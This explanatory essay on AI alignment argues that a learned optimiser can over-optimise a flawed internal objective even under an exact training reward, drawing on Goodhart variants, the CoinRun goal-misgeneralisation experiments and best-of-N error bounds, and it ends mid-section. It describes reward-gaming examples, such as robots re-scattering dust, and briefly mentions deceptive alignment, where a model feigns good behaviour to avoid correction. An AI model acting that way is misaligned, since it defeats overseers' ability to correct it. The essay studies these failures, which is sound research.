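# How a learned optimiser can over-optimise its own internal objective, even when the training reward is exact

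## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Machine learning searches for a model by adjusting its parameters, scoring the resulting behaviour, and keeping the adjustments that raise the score. Sometimes the trained model also works by searching. It scores possible actions or plans by a standard of its own and takes the highest-scoring one. This inner standard forms during training without anyone writing it down, and it may be only a stand-in for the training score. Over-optimisation of a learned objective happens when the model optimises the stand-in further than training tested, to the point where results get worse by the training score. The claim is that this can happen even if the training score is exactly right.

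Most writing on over-optimisation concerns faults in the training reward. Developers of language models have no formula for what they want, so they train on a substitute built from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks, and heavy training on the substitute produces models that look good under evaluation without being good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of such failures, places Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target) in the gap between what people want and what they reward. The claim about learned objectives assumes there is no such gap. It supposes an exact reward, meaning one that gives the correct score in every situation, including situations that never come up in training. Developers don't have such a reward in practice, but the assumption is useful because anything that goes wrong under an exact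 reward must have some other cause.

### Training and the learned optimiser

The training reward is a score of a model's behaviour, which the training process uses to select among models. Gradient descent, the standard method, slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have improved the score on the current examples. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as a process in which a computation inside the model gains influence when the actions it causes earn reward.

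The subject's vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs and can't be settled by its behaviour alone. A system can also be the product of optimisation without being an optimiser. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which a designer chose by searching through possible caps for one that keeps water in, but which doesn't search for anything itself. Image classifiers generally aren't optimisers either, but a network that predicts the outcomes of candidate plans and picks the plan with the best predicted outcome is one.

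When training produces a network that searches over options, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they take to be the opposite of "meta". "Learned optimiser" is the plainer name. Its internal objective, or mesa-objective, is the criterion by which it scores its options. The learned optimiser is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, rather than a second agent inside the network.

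In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring how strongly a system searches in bits. His method ranks every possible outcome by the objective, finds the share of outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved, and takes the base-two logarithm of one over that share. An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the range represents 10 bits, and one in the best millionth about 20. Each further bit halves the share. The number measures how rare the result is, not how much work it took, so a clever search and a brute-force search that reach the same outcome get the same figure. It also depends on what one counts as the range of possible outcomes. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate it exactly for most real problems. In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, a series of posts from 2019, David Manheim thought the definition was right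 in theory but that a better understanding was still needed.

Hubinger and colleagues use the same unit in an argument for why training would produce search at all. Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own distinct policy, and suppose training has P bits of optimisation to spend. Building a model that can apply s bits of search of its own costs f(s) of those bits. Training must spread the remainder over all N situations, whereas the model's own search works afresh, at full strength, in whichever situation it meets. The optimisation that reaches each situation is then

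(P − f(s)) / N + s.

If each extra bit of search takes more training to build than the last, this total peaks where f′(s) = N. Another bit of internal search is worth building as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training. Search is therefore a poor use of training in a monotonous environment, where well-tuned habits do better, but an excellent use in a varied one. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. It establishes a pressure towards search but doesn't show that gradient descent can produce it.

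### Inner and outer alignment

A learned optimiser can end up pursuing something its developers didn't intend in two ways. The training reward may not match their intention, which is the problem of outer alignment, or the optimiser's internal objective may not match the training reward, which is the problem of inner alignment. Stipulating that the reward is exact solves the outer problem but not the inner one.

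Why doesn't exactness help with both? Write R for the training reward, U for the internal objective, θ for the model's parameters and π(θ) for the policy the model follows. Hubinger and colleagues describe the arrangement, for an ideally competent model, as one maximisation nested in another:

- training chooses θ to maximise the expected value of R(π(θ));
- the model chooses π(θ) to maximise the expected value of U, where U itself depends on θ.

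The internal objective appears only in the second line. It affects the training score only through the policy it produces, so two models with different objectives and the same policy on the training data get the same score. R may well give the right answer for situations outside the training data, but training never evaluates R there. Once training ends, the reward is no longer used, and the model computes its actions from U. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the current textbook version, that the two objectives "only have to agree on the training data". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise concludes that finite feedback cannot guarantee that a model learns the intended objective.

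A learned optimiser is pseudo-aligned when its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not elsewhere. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red, so reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of the door.

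Biological evolution is the usual real-life comparison. It selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans pursue food, company and comfort, and sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy that won't survive intense scrutiny, and that assessment seems right.

Over-optimisation is narrower than pseudo-alignment. The maze agent fails because somebody changed the colour of the doors. A model that over-optimises can fail without any outside change, because its own search can lead it to options that training never reached, and these may be the ones that score highest on its internal objective.

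### Goodhart's law

This kind of failure is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four forms. Vika Krakovna and Ramana Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, applied all four to learned optimisers. They noted that these failures can arise during learning even when the specification the developers implemented is ideal, and they paired each form with a type of misalignment from Hubinger and colleagues. They offered the pairings as a proposal and invited corrections, but the pairings do supply concrete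 cases.

The regressional form requires only noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, then picking the option with the highest proxy value also favours options with large positive errors, and the goal comes out lower than the proxy suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure. The effect is mild in their simple model, where selecting on the proxy still gives a better result than not selecting, but the improvement is smaller than the proxy suggested. The counterpart inside a model is an objective that is a slightly noisy copy of the reward.

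In the extremal form, very high proxy values occur only in unusual states of the world, where the relationship people observed between the proxy and the goal in ordinary states no longer holds. Sometimes this is because the learned relationship was too simple, as when a curve looks straight over a short stretch, and sometimes because the world works differently in those states, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed. Krakovna and Kumar illustrate their pairing with a cleaning robot whose internal objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. In training, pursuing that objective keeps floors clean. If the robot later gets a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so, because that gives it more to sweep.

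Causal Goodhart effects occur when an intervention raises the proxy but bypasses the causal link that makes the proxy and the goal move together. For example, a teacher can raise test scores by altering them, without pupils learning anything. In the matching robot example, a robot that aims to get dust into its vacuum cleaner cleans floors until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant instead.

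The adversarial form requires a second agent that has its own goals and exploits the proxy. In the standard story, which may be apocryphal, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras. The machine learning version is deceptive alignment, in which a model understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its objective. Deceptive alignment has a large literature, but the over-optimisation claim doesn't depend on it, because a model can over-optimise without any notion of the training process.

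### A worked example

Let an action be a single number x, say the amount of fertiliser to put on a field, and let its true value be

V(x) = x − x²/20.

A little fertiliser helps a crop, each additional unit helps less, and past a certain point adding more harms it. The training reward is exactly V. The model's internal objective is U(x) = x, or "more is better". During training the model can apply at most 8 units.

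The slope of V is 1 − x/10, which is positive for every x below 10, so U and V rank every pair of actions between 0 and 8 the same way. A model that maximises either one picks 8 and earns 4.8. No reward signal, however exact, can favour one model over the other, and more training runs with the same limit would not change this. Their choices can differ once the limit rises above 10.

| Largest x within reach | Choice of the model maximising U | True value of that choice | Best true value within reach |
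|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (training) | 8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 30 | −15 | 5 |

A model with the right objective would stop at x = 10 and receive a reward of 5 in every row from the second down. The reward function would have returned −15 for x = 30, but x = 30 never came up in training.

The internal objective is numerically wrong even in training. At x = 8 it gives 8, while the true value is 4.8. Training that scores only the model's actions misses this error, because it doesn't change any of the model's choices during training. Checking the model's internal scores against the reward would have caught it. Someone who cautiously extends the model's reach beyond 8 will see results improve before they get worse, because the true value rises until x = 10 and doesn't fall below the training level until x passes 12.

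In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an extremal effect in which the "learned relationship was too simple". They give the example of a fitted curve that omits higher-order terms because those terms are small in the observed region. Here the omitted term is x²/20, though it is harmless up to 8 because it doesn't change the ranking.

In the table, extra power makes options available that did not exist in training. Harder search over a fixed set of options gives the same result if large values of x are rare. Suppose the share of options with at least a given x halves with every two additional units. Then finding x = 8 takes 4 bits of optimisation, x = 10 takes 5, x = 20 takes 10 and x = 30 takes 15. A model sampling at random would need to look at about 16 options to find an 8 and about 33,000 to find a 30. Going from 4 bits to 15 turns a gain of 4.8 into a loss of 15. How the damage grows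 depends on the shape of V and on how the options are distributed, and other shapes lead to much less damage.

The example proves only that this kind of over-optimisation is possible, since V was chosen to bend downwards and U was chosen not to. It still refutes the idea that getting the reward right is enough. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the same point about AI motivations in general. AIs that behave identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated their behaviour.

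### Manheim's three cases

The fourth post in Manheim's 2019 series is an early direct treatment of over-optimisation by learned optimisers. Manheim said the ideas were unfinished, but distinguished three ways Goodhart's law can affect a learned optimiser.

- The model outsmarts the process that selected it, finding ways around that process's less intelligent picture of the world. Manheim put the classic runaway-superintelligence stories in this class.
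- The model uses a poorer picture of the world than the selection process does. It might treat some factor as constant that the selection process knows can vary, and so walk into a failure the selection process could have avoided.
- The model has different goals from the selection process, and the ordinary troubles between a principal and an agent follow, as between an owner and a hired manager.

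The claim under an exact reward is about a model whose goal differs from the reward. A model whose objective is identical to the reward can still get bad results if its picture of the world is poor, but a capable model has every reason to fix its forecasts. Outsmarting the selection process is less a separate fault than the condition under which a difference in goals becomes harmful. Manheim also pointed out that a learned optimiser which acts directly on the world cannot reconsider the parameters that selection gave it. If the relationship between proxy and goal changes, the optimiser carries on as before.

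### The five premises

Put together, the argument needs five things to be true of the same model.

1. The model searches: it compares options by an objective represented inside it.
2. That objective differs from the training reward.
3. After training, the model can search harder or more widely than it could before.
4. The difference between objective and reward is large where the internal objective is highest.
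5. Nothing corrects the difference in time.

The argument fails if any one of these assumptions is false. They are not fully independent. A model with no internal objective has nothing that could differ from the reward, and if the objective and the reward are the same, they cannot differ greatly at the top of the ranking. But each assumption can be challenged separately, and the fertiliser model shows what each failure would look like.

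A network that doesn't search, and has only learned the habit "apply 8", will keep applying 8 when 30 becomes available, and will keep scoring 4.8. In training it behaved the same as the maximiser. Many trained networks may be like this, or may be collections of habits with a little search in places. A habit can still work badly in new conditions, but it doesn't seek out extreme options.

If training happens to instil V itself, extra power is harmless or slightly helpful, since the model moves from 8 to 10 and stays there. Whether extra power does harm therefore depends on which of the objectives that fit the training data a real training process tends to produce, and we can't infer this just from the fact that many objectives fit.

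Extra reach is the premise people accept most readily, because developers routinely give deployed models more time, more tools and a less restricted setting than they had in training. The argument still depends on it, since with a ceiling of 12 units the wrong objective causes almost no loss.

Informal versions of the argument tend to skip the requirement about where the difference lies. An internal objective can be badly wrong about thousands of options without consequence if the model would reject them anyway. Errors matter among the options it ranks highest, because search picks from those. Even there, the error has to be large enough. With x²/200 in place of x²/20, the true value at x = 30 is 25.5, far better than anything the model achieved in training, although U is still the wrong objective.

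People can correct the problem if they watch the crop, notice that yields have started to fall, and lower the limit or retrain the model. Whether they manage it in time depends partly on the size of the steps, since moving from 8 to 30 one unit at a time gives ample warning and a single jump gives none. The model might also correct itself, if it treats U as its current estimate of something else and revises the estimate when results are disappointing. A model that pursues U for its own sake has no reason to do this, because x = 30 is the best result it has had as measured by U.

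## Why would the internal objective differ from an exact reward?

The argument's second premise is that the internal objective differs from the training reward. This can happen even when the reward is exact, because training shapes the model's objective only indirectly, by pushing its behaviour towards higher reward.

### Training scores behaviour

In the nested maximisation that Hubinger and colleagues describe, the internal objective U affects the reward R only through the policy it produces. If a small change to the model's parameters alters U but none of the model's choices in training, the reward stays the same. The gradient in that direction is therefore zero, so training neither encourages the change nor undoes it.

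This can happen even when the training data contain enough information to identify the right objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment in which the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp always comes on ten seconds later. The reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants light will both press as often as they can and earn the same reward. An observer could work out from the ten-second delay that the reward is for the light, but training scores only the presses, which are identical for both agents, so it doesn't favour the agent that wants light.

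In a related result, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training on feedback about behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest model, even when all the feedback is correct. In their running example, a model answers questions about weather reports. Developers can check its answers about temperature but not about sunshine, which the reports don't record. The model might learn to give its own best guess, or to give whatever answer an evaluator would mark as true. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a model that learned either one gets full marks.

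The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't give the probability of failure. The theorem's evaluator can also go wrong after training, which an exact reward never does, so a model that imitated an exact evaluator would do no harm. But the theorem holds because a training method that doesn't favour either of two capable models can't be relied on to pick the better one, and this is also true when the reward is exact.

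Developers do have some ways to influence a network's internals. They can penalise large parameters, though Hubinger and colleagues regard such selection as very coarse. They can also write the search procedure by hand and train a separate component to predict the reward. Training then penalises a bad prediction even when it happens to lead to a good action. The fertiliser model's training included no such penalty. But outside the range of the training data, the predictor is as unconstrained as any other learned objective.

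### Three kinds of pseudo-alignment

Hubinger and colleagues sort pseudo-aligned models by the reason they do well in training. That reason determines how better search affects the models.

In *proxy alignment*, the model pursues a quantity that rises along with the reward. Hubinger and colleagues draw this as a causal graph, with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it raises. The robot that counts the dusty floors it has swept is an example of side-effect alignment. The arrow runs from its internal objective U to the reward R, because sweeping makes floors clean. The robot whose objective is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner is an example of instrumental alignment. Here the arrow runs from R to U, because cleaning the floor is the easiest way to fill the vacuum. In the general case, a third quantity X raises both, so the model raises X to increase U, and the reward goes up as a by-product.

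A proxy-aligned model behaves well only while the best way it has found to raise U also raises R. Better search finds more ways to raise U, and both robots stop cleaning once they find one that works better than cleaning, even though their objectives haven't changed. Better search does no damage if the rewarded behaviour is still the best way to raise U.

In *approximate alignment*, U is meant to be the same function as R, but the network can't represent R perfectly. This can be fairly benign. If U and R never differ by more than ε on any option, the model may overrate the option it picks by up to ε and underrate the option that is best under R by up to ε, so its pick falls short of the best by at most 2ε, however hard it searches. But a network fitted to training data may have small errors on that data and large errors elsewhere, in which case this bound doesn't hold for the new options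 that stronger search can reach.

In *suboptimality alignment*, the model has the wrong objective but behaves well because of an error or limitation in how it pursues that objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that wants to minimise the total amount of stuff. It wrongly believes that cleaning up dirt destroys it, so it keeps the room clean until it learns enough physics to know that the dirt still exists. They also describe a case without false beliefs, in which a simple strategy for achieving the model's objective happens to please the designers and a complicated one doesn't. The model behaves well until it has run long enough to think of the complicated strategy.

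Better reasoning is most clearly harmful in the last kind, because it repairs the flaw that the good behaviour depended on. This also makes test results harder to interpret, since a developer who sees such a robot misbehave after an upgrade might blame the upgrade, although the objective was wrong all along.

### Why training might favour a proxy

So far this shows only that training permits a wrong objective. There are several reasons to think it may also favour one.

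One reason is that the training data may not distinguish the reward from many other objectives. A learned optimiser could do well in training while pursuing any of the others, which would make it pseudo-aligned. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most learned optimisers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. This argument doesn't settle the matter, though, because a learner with a strong bias towards the right objective would find it however many alternatives there were.

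More specifically, a proxy objective can reduce the computation needed to choose actions. A robot whose objective is the final reward has to work out, in each new building, which of its actions will eventually earn some. A robot whose objective is defined in terms of dust already has part of that information and can use its computing to plan a route. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation, because training identifies once which quantities lead to reward and builds them into the objective. This helps only if the relationship between proxy and reward is fairly stable, though it needn't be perfect. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) cites 2010 work by Singh and others, who noted that agents with limited experience or computing often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy.

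This pressure is easy to underrate because it comes from the reward itself. An exact reward correctly gives a higher score to the model that acts better, and when thinking time is short, that may be the model with the proxy. Developers strengthen the pressure when they penalise thinking time. The penalty may make learned search less likely to arise, but it favours ready-made proxies if search does arise.

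Training may also favour a wrong objective because it is simpler. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and among the many wrong objectives that fit the data, some are probably simpler than the right one. The order in which a model gains abilities may matter too. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, each of which has to help given what is already there. A model that pursues a proxy must predict how its actions affect the proxy. A model that pursues the reward by way of the proxy must also predict how the proxy affects the reward, and this second ability is useless without the first. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to become good at pursuing proxies before they become aligned, if they become aligned at all. They call the argument informal, and it assumes that the model's computation divides neatly into these two abilities.

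Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, put the trade-off between simplicity and reward into a formula. They analyse an idealised Bayesian learner that has seen n trajectories, meaning recorded runs through the environment. To leading order, the learner prefers the policy with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n,

where G is the policy's regret (how far its reward falls short of the best possible) and λ measures its complexity. A policy that is simpler by Δλ but has extra regret ΔG wins at first. It loses its lead at the point where

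n / log n = Δλ / ΔG.

Elliott and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated mouse searching an 11-by-11 grid for cheese. In their main setting, the cheese appeared at a random location in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. The transitions were abrupt, and the estimated complexity rose with each one, averaging about 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases across 25 trained models. The researchers chose this setting because it produced both transitions most often. In some other settings, the mouse skipped the corner-seeking phase.

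The formula shows why an exact reward may not be enough. If two policies earn the same reward in training, ΔG is zero and the learner favours the simpler one however long training lasts. If they earn different rewards only in rare situations, ΔG is small and the learner switches to the better policy late. With Δλ = 200, roughly the difference between the mouse's last two phases, the better policy takes over after about 250,000 trajectories if ΔG = 0.01 and about 3 million if ΔG = 0.001. These figures only illustrate the scaling, because it is still unclear how closely gradient descent follows the idealised learner.

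### What the error decomposition proves

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that real training always leaves some gap, however good the objective that developers write down. They start from a standard result in learning theory. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f over all the situations it will meet after training, where lower is better, and consider four models:

- f*, the best possible;
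- f₁, the best that the chosen architecture can represent;
- f₂, the one within that architecture that does best on the training data;
- f₃, the one that training actually returns.

The shortfall of the trained model then splits into three parts:

L(f₃) − L(f*) = [L(f₃) − L(f₂)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₁) − L(f*)].

The first bracket is optimisation error, which arises because training stops before it finds the best fit to the data. The second is estimation error, which arises because the data are finite and differ from the world. The third is approximation error, which arises because the network's size is limited.

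Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as at least zero. The first can be negative, because a model that stops training early sometimes does better on new data than the one that fits the old data best. This doesn't affect their conclusion much, because the total can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the errors are zero or happen to cancel.

An exact reward removes none of these errors. Estimation error is the most relevant, because it changes the objective that training optimises. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leaves, because the insects in its training photographs were sitting on leaves. Every label was correct, but the photographs didn't include enough insects on other backgrounds.

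The decomposition isn't enough to establish the second premise. L measures behaviour, and the same equation holds for a straight line fitted to ten points, which has no objective and doesn't search. The decomposition therefore can't show that the trained model is an optimiser, or that the shortfall is in an objective. It also doesn't show that the gap is harmful, because a positive number can be tiny. Maier and colleagues argue for harm in a separate, weaker step, which depends on how often very large errors occur compared with very large real gains. They accept that nobody can work this out in advance for a given system. They judge the harmful case to be a plausible default, but this doesn't follow from the decomposition.

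### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration that a model can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The character starts at the left of each level, and the only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

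The reward was correct throughout, and it would have given the agents a poor score in the test levels. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues took the term from Shah, Varma and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, and distinguishes it from cases where developers specify the wrong goal.

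The coin did have some influence. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the trained agents missed it less often. It is also hard to say what single goal the network had learned. Its actor chooses moves, and its critic estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it, past the spot with the highest estimate, in all 114 cases where it got that far.

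So the actor was not choosing its moves by the critic's estimates, and "go right" may have been a habit that involved no search. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisers. It doesn't demonstrate over-optimisation either, because the agents didn't search any harder after the researchers moved the coin. It does establish the weaker point that an agent can learn a wrong goal even when its reward is correct and its behaviour is competent.

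Another of their tasks comes closer to over-optimisation. Agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck and collecting them was a good proxy for reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

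Which proxy an agent learns is hard to predict from the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it generalised more by colour than by shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that their own maze agents tended to generalise more by shape. Both groups used image-processing networks and similar training methods.

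### Would more varied training close the gap?

One could object that the only problem with the CoinRun agents was a bad training set. If the reward is exact, developers could place the coin throughout the levels and correct any wrong goal by training further on that reward.

In CoinRun this works quite well. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent then went for coins wherever they were. Training only had to break the link between the coin and the wall, not cover every place where a coin might later appear. Varying the location was less effective in a maze task with cheese in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues widened the area where the cheese could appear, but the agent still relied on location until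 the area was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, showed when ordinary training can fail. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than an amount C short on the true goal. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can lose at most α on average. In practice, training produces a policy within some tolerance ε of the best, so it can produce a proxy-seeking policy if α is no greater than ε. If a share β of levels is distinguishing after deployment, that policy can then lose more than βC on average. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

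Their experiments suggest that it is common when distinguishing levels are rare. Standard training on randomly drawn levels failed in two of their three gridworld tasks until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, while about 1% was enough in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough for every task.

One tested remedy replaces random sampling of levels with an adversary that picks the levels on which the current policy has the most regret. Training then tries to make that worst-case regret as small as possible. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. In theory, then, this training removes policies that pursue the proxy at the expense of the true reward.

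The method helped a lot, but not always. In the task with cheese in the corner, every version succeeded when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing levels, while standard training failed. The strongest version succeeded in all three tasks at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best achievable reward. With a more realistic estimate, the same adversary did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests task. If the training distribution had no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to select unless it could create some by editing other levels.

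Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels the adversary finds, and they point out that real rewards may be wrong in just such corner cases. An exact reward is valuable here because it guarantees that the assumption holds, but the adversary still has to find those levels.

That problem may get harder as the reward gets more complicated. Hubinger and colleagues say that, for every wrong objective that is easier to learn than the right one, adversarial training must include a situation where the two disagree and the model gains by following the right one. If ease of learning depends on length in bits, the number of these wrong objectives grows exponentially with the length of the right one. But one situation can eliminate many of them at once. If trainers could find situations that each eliminated half of those remaining, the number of situations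 needed would grow only in proportion to that length.

Training for longer is a weaker remedy than adding variety. In the one task Abdel Sadek and colleagues report, training for substantially longer made the standard method only slightly more robust. To see what happens when the goal of training changes, Brown and Young trained 108 agents, most of them to seek one object for 3 million steps and then another for 3 million more. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects in 276 pairings. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one.

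This shows that new training doesn't automatically erase an old goal, but not that old goals resist correction. The second-stage mazes for these agents contained only the new goal object, so pursuing the old one never reduced their reward. Brown and Young also used only one network design and trained each agent once.

Even with varied training and good coverage, the internal objective can differ from the reward for two further reasons. First, if the model has too little capacity or computation time to pursue the reward directly, a proxy may be the best it can do, and more data won't change that. Second, the model could represent the reward as a fact about the world instead of as its objective. Hubinger and colleagues expect that enough varied training will force the model to represent the reward somehow, but a model that represented it only as a fact could behave perfectly in training and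 still have a different objective.

The objection is therefore right under certain conditions. Training has to include situations where the proxy and the reward differ, often enough that ignoring them lowers the reward by enough for training to correct it. The model has to be able to represent and pursue the right objective, and deployment has to stay within the range of situations that training could sample from. Developers can come close to meeting these conditions for a game with a known level generator.

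Over-optimisation makes the last condition the hardest to meet. The model may reach situations where its objective and the reward differ only by searching harder than it did in training, and moving the coin or redrawing the maze would not produce those situations. Developers would have to train the model with as much search time and as many tools as it will later have, and apply the exact reward to whatever it finds. A model trained with one second of planning per move and later given an hour would not meet this condition, however many levels it had seen.

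## How does the damage grow as the model optimises harder?

Suppose training has ended and left the model with an internal objective that is wrong in some fixed way. A more capable model might also have a better objective, but here only the search improves, so the model keeps finding options that score higher on the same wrong objective. The harm depends less on how wrong the objective is on average than on where the errors are and how large they get, and sometimes there is no harm.

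V(x) is the exact training reward of an option x, U(x) is the model's internal score for it, and E(x) = U(x) − V(x) is the error. A positive error means the model overrates the option.

### Small errors everywhere

The 2ε bound for approximate alignment has a short proof. Suppose U and V differ by at most ε on every option. Let a be the option with the highest U, which the model picks, and let b be the option with the highest V. Then

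V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because a has the highest internal score. The proof doesn't depend on optimisation power, so even a model that searches a trillion options ends up within 0.02 of the best of them when ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same algebra shows more exactly that the loss V(b) − V(a) is at most E(a) − E(b). An error that is the same for every option therefore causes no loss, however large it is. The model loses value only if it overrates its pick more than it overrates the best option.

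This applies when an optimiser maximises one function in place of another, whether U is a reward that somebody wrote down or a score inside a network. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a related bound for best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one that a separate reward model scores highest. The bound grows with the reward model's largest error but stays finite as N grows.

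A single badly overrated option is enough to break the guarantee, even one that becomes available only after training.

### What training can bound

Training checks only samples, so at best it can keep the average error small over the options that come up. It may not achieve even that, since the fertiliser model got a perfect score with an objective that was numerically wrong throughout. But suppose training does achieve a small average absolute error δ.

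If we select the best 1/n of the options by U, the total error in this group can't exceed the total error over all the options. The group has only 1/n as many options, so its average error is at most nδ. Each extra bit of optimisation halves the group and so doubles this limit.

The limit is reachable. For example, a model might score 9,900 of 10,000 options exactly, all below 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but give a score of 1 to the other 100, which are worthless. The average error is 0.01, and a random check of 50 options would have about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. Yet selecting the top 1% by U, which takes 6.6 bits, yields only worthless options. At 7 bits the limit is 1.28, which is more than the whole scale, so from there on an average error of 0.01 guarantees nothing.

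Most objectives with an average error of 0.01 are nothing like this one. But selection pushes towards this kind of error, because being overrated is one way to get a high score.

Squared error gives a better guarantee because it counts large mistakes more heavily. If the root-mean-square error is ε, the average error in the top 1/n is at most √n·ε. With ε = 0.01, this guarantee lasts for about 13 bits instead of 7. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a similar result for best-of-N sampling. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, their limit on the loss is

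C/N + √N·ε,

where C is larger when the language model rarely produces good answers. The C/N term falls as N grows, since more samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The √N·ε term rises, since more samples also make it likelier that a badly overrated answer is among them. The N that balances the two grows only as ε to the power −2/3. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, that means about 20 samples.

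A rising upper limit doesn't prove that the loss rises, but Huang and colleagues also proved that, for any N above a small constant, best-of-N loses about √N·ε in some cases. They also showed that no selection method can avoid loss entirely, since every method has some case where it falls short of a good policy by at least a quarter of √C·ε. That part of the loss comes from the bad scores themselves, while the part that grows with N comes from trusting them too much.

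The theorem applies unchanged to a planner inside a model that draws N candidate plans and carries out the one with the highest U, because this is best-of-N sampling. But its premise, that the average error on the candidates is small, is harder to satisfy for an internal objective. Developers can fit a reward model to answers from the same language model that will later supply the candidates, which keeps the average error on those candidates small. Nobody fits an internal objective to the plans that a deployed model will consider. If new tools or longer searches change which plans come up, N times the average error in training no longer bounds the error on the chosen plan.

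### Independent errors with thin tails

These are worst cases. To see what a typical case might look like, we have to say how the errors are distributed.

The simplest assumption is that E is random noise. Suppose V follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the options, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and E is independent of V and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Then U is also normal, with variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and standard deviation of about 1.118. Options with internal score U have an average true value of U/1.25 = 0.8U.

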